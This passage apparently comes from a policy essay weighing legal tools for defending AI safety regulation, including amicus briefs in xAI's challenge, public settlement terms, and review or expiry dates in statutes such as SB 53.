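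**Amicus briefs** are cheap, and they are often the only way into a case that someone else started. In a case like xAI's, safety groups might do more good by explaining how a safety report differs from a data summary and asking the court to leave safety reports out of its ruling than by adding another argument for California. But judges can ignore amicus briefs, and a brief can't add missing evidence to the record.

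**Settlements with public terms.** Settling makes sense when a claim is strong but a ruling on it might set an awkward precedent. But nobody outside the case can learn from secret terms like those in the Garcia settlement. An attorney general can insist on publishing the terms and can ask a court to enforce them. An injured family can do the same, but the company will probably pay less for a public settlement, and it is unfair to expect a family to accept less money for everyone else's benefit. Even a public settlement binds only the company that signed it.

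A legislature can fix a court's bad reading of a statute, but it needs a reason to return to the subject, and an expiry or review date can provide one. Congress gave Section 230 no expiry date and did not narrow it for 22 years. The law behind the NSA's phone records program was due to expire on June 1, 2015, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. Expiry dates are risky for safety laws, though, because an industry that dislikes a law only has to block its renewal. A required review is weaker but safer. SB 53 includes a modest one, under which a state agency must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year.

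Review dates would not help if the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court accepted xAI's constitutional argument. The states would then have to wait for judges to narrow the ruling, and judges took 39 years to narrow the one on dialed telephone numbers.
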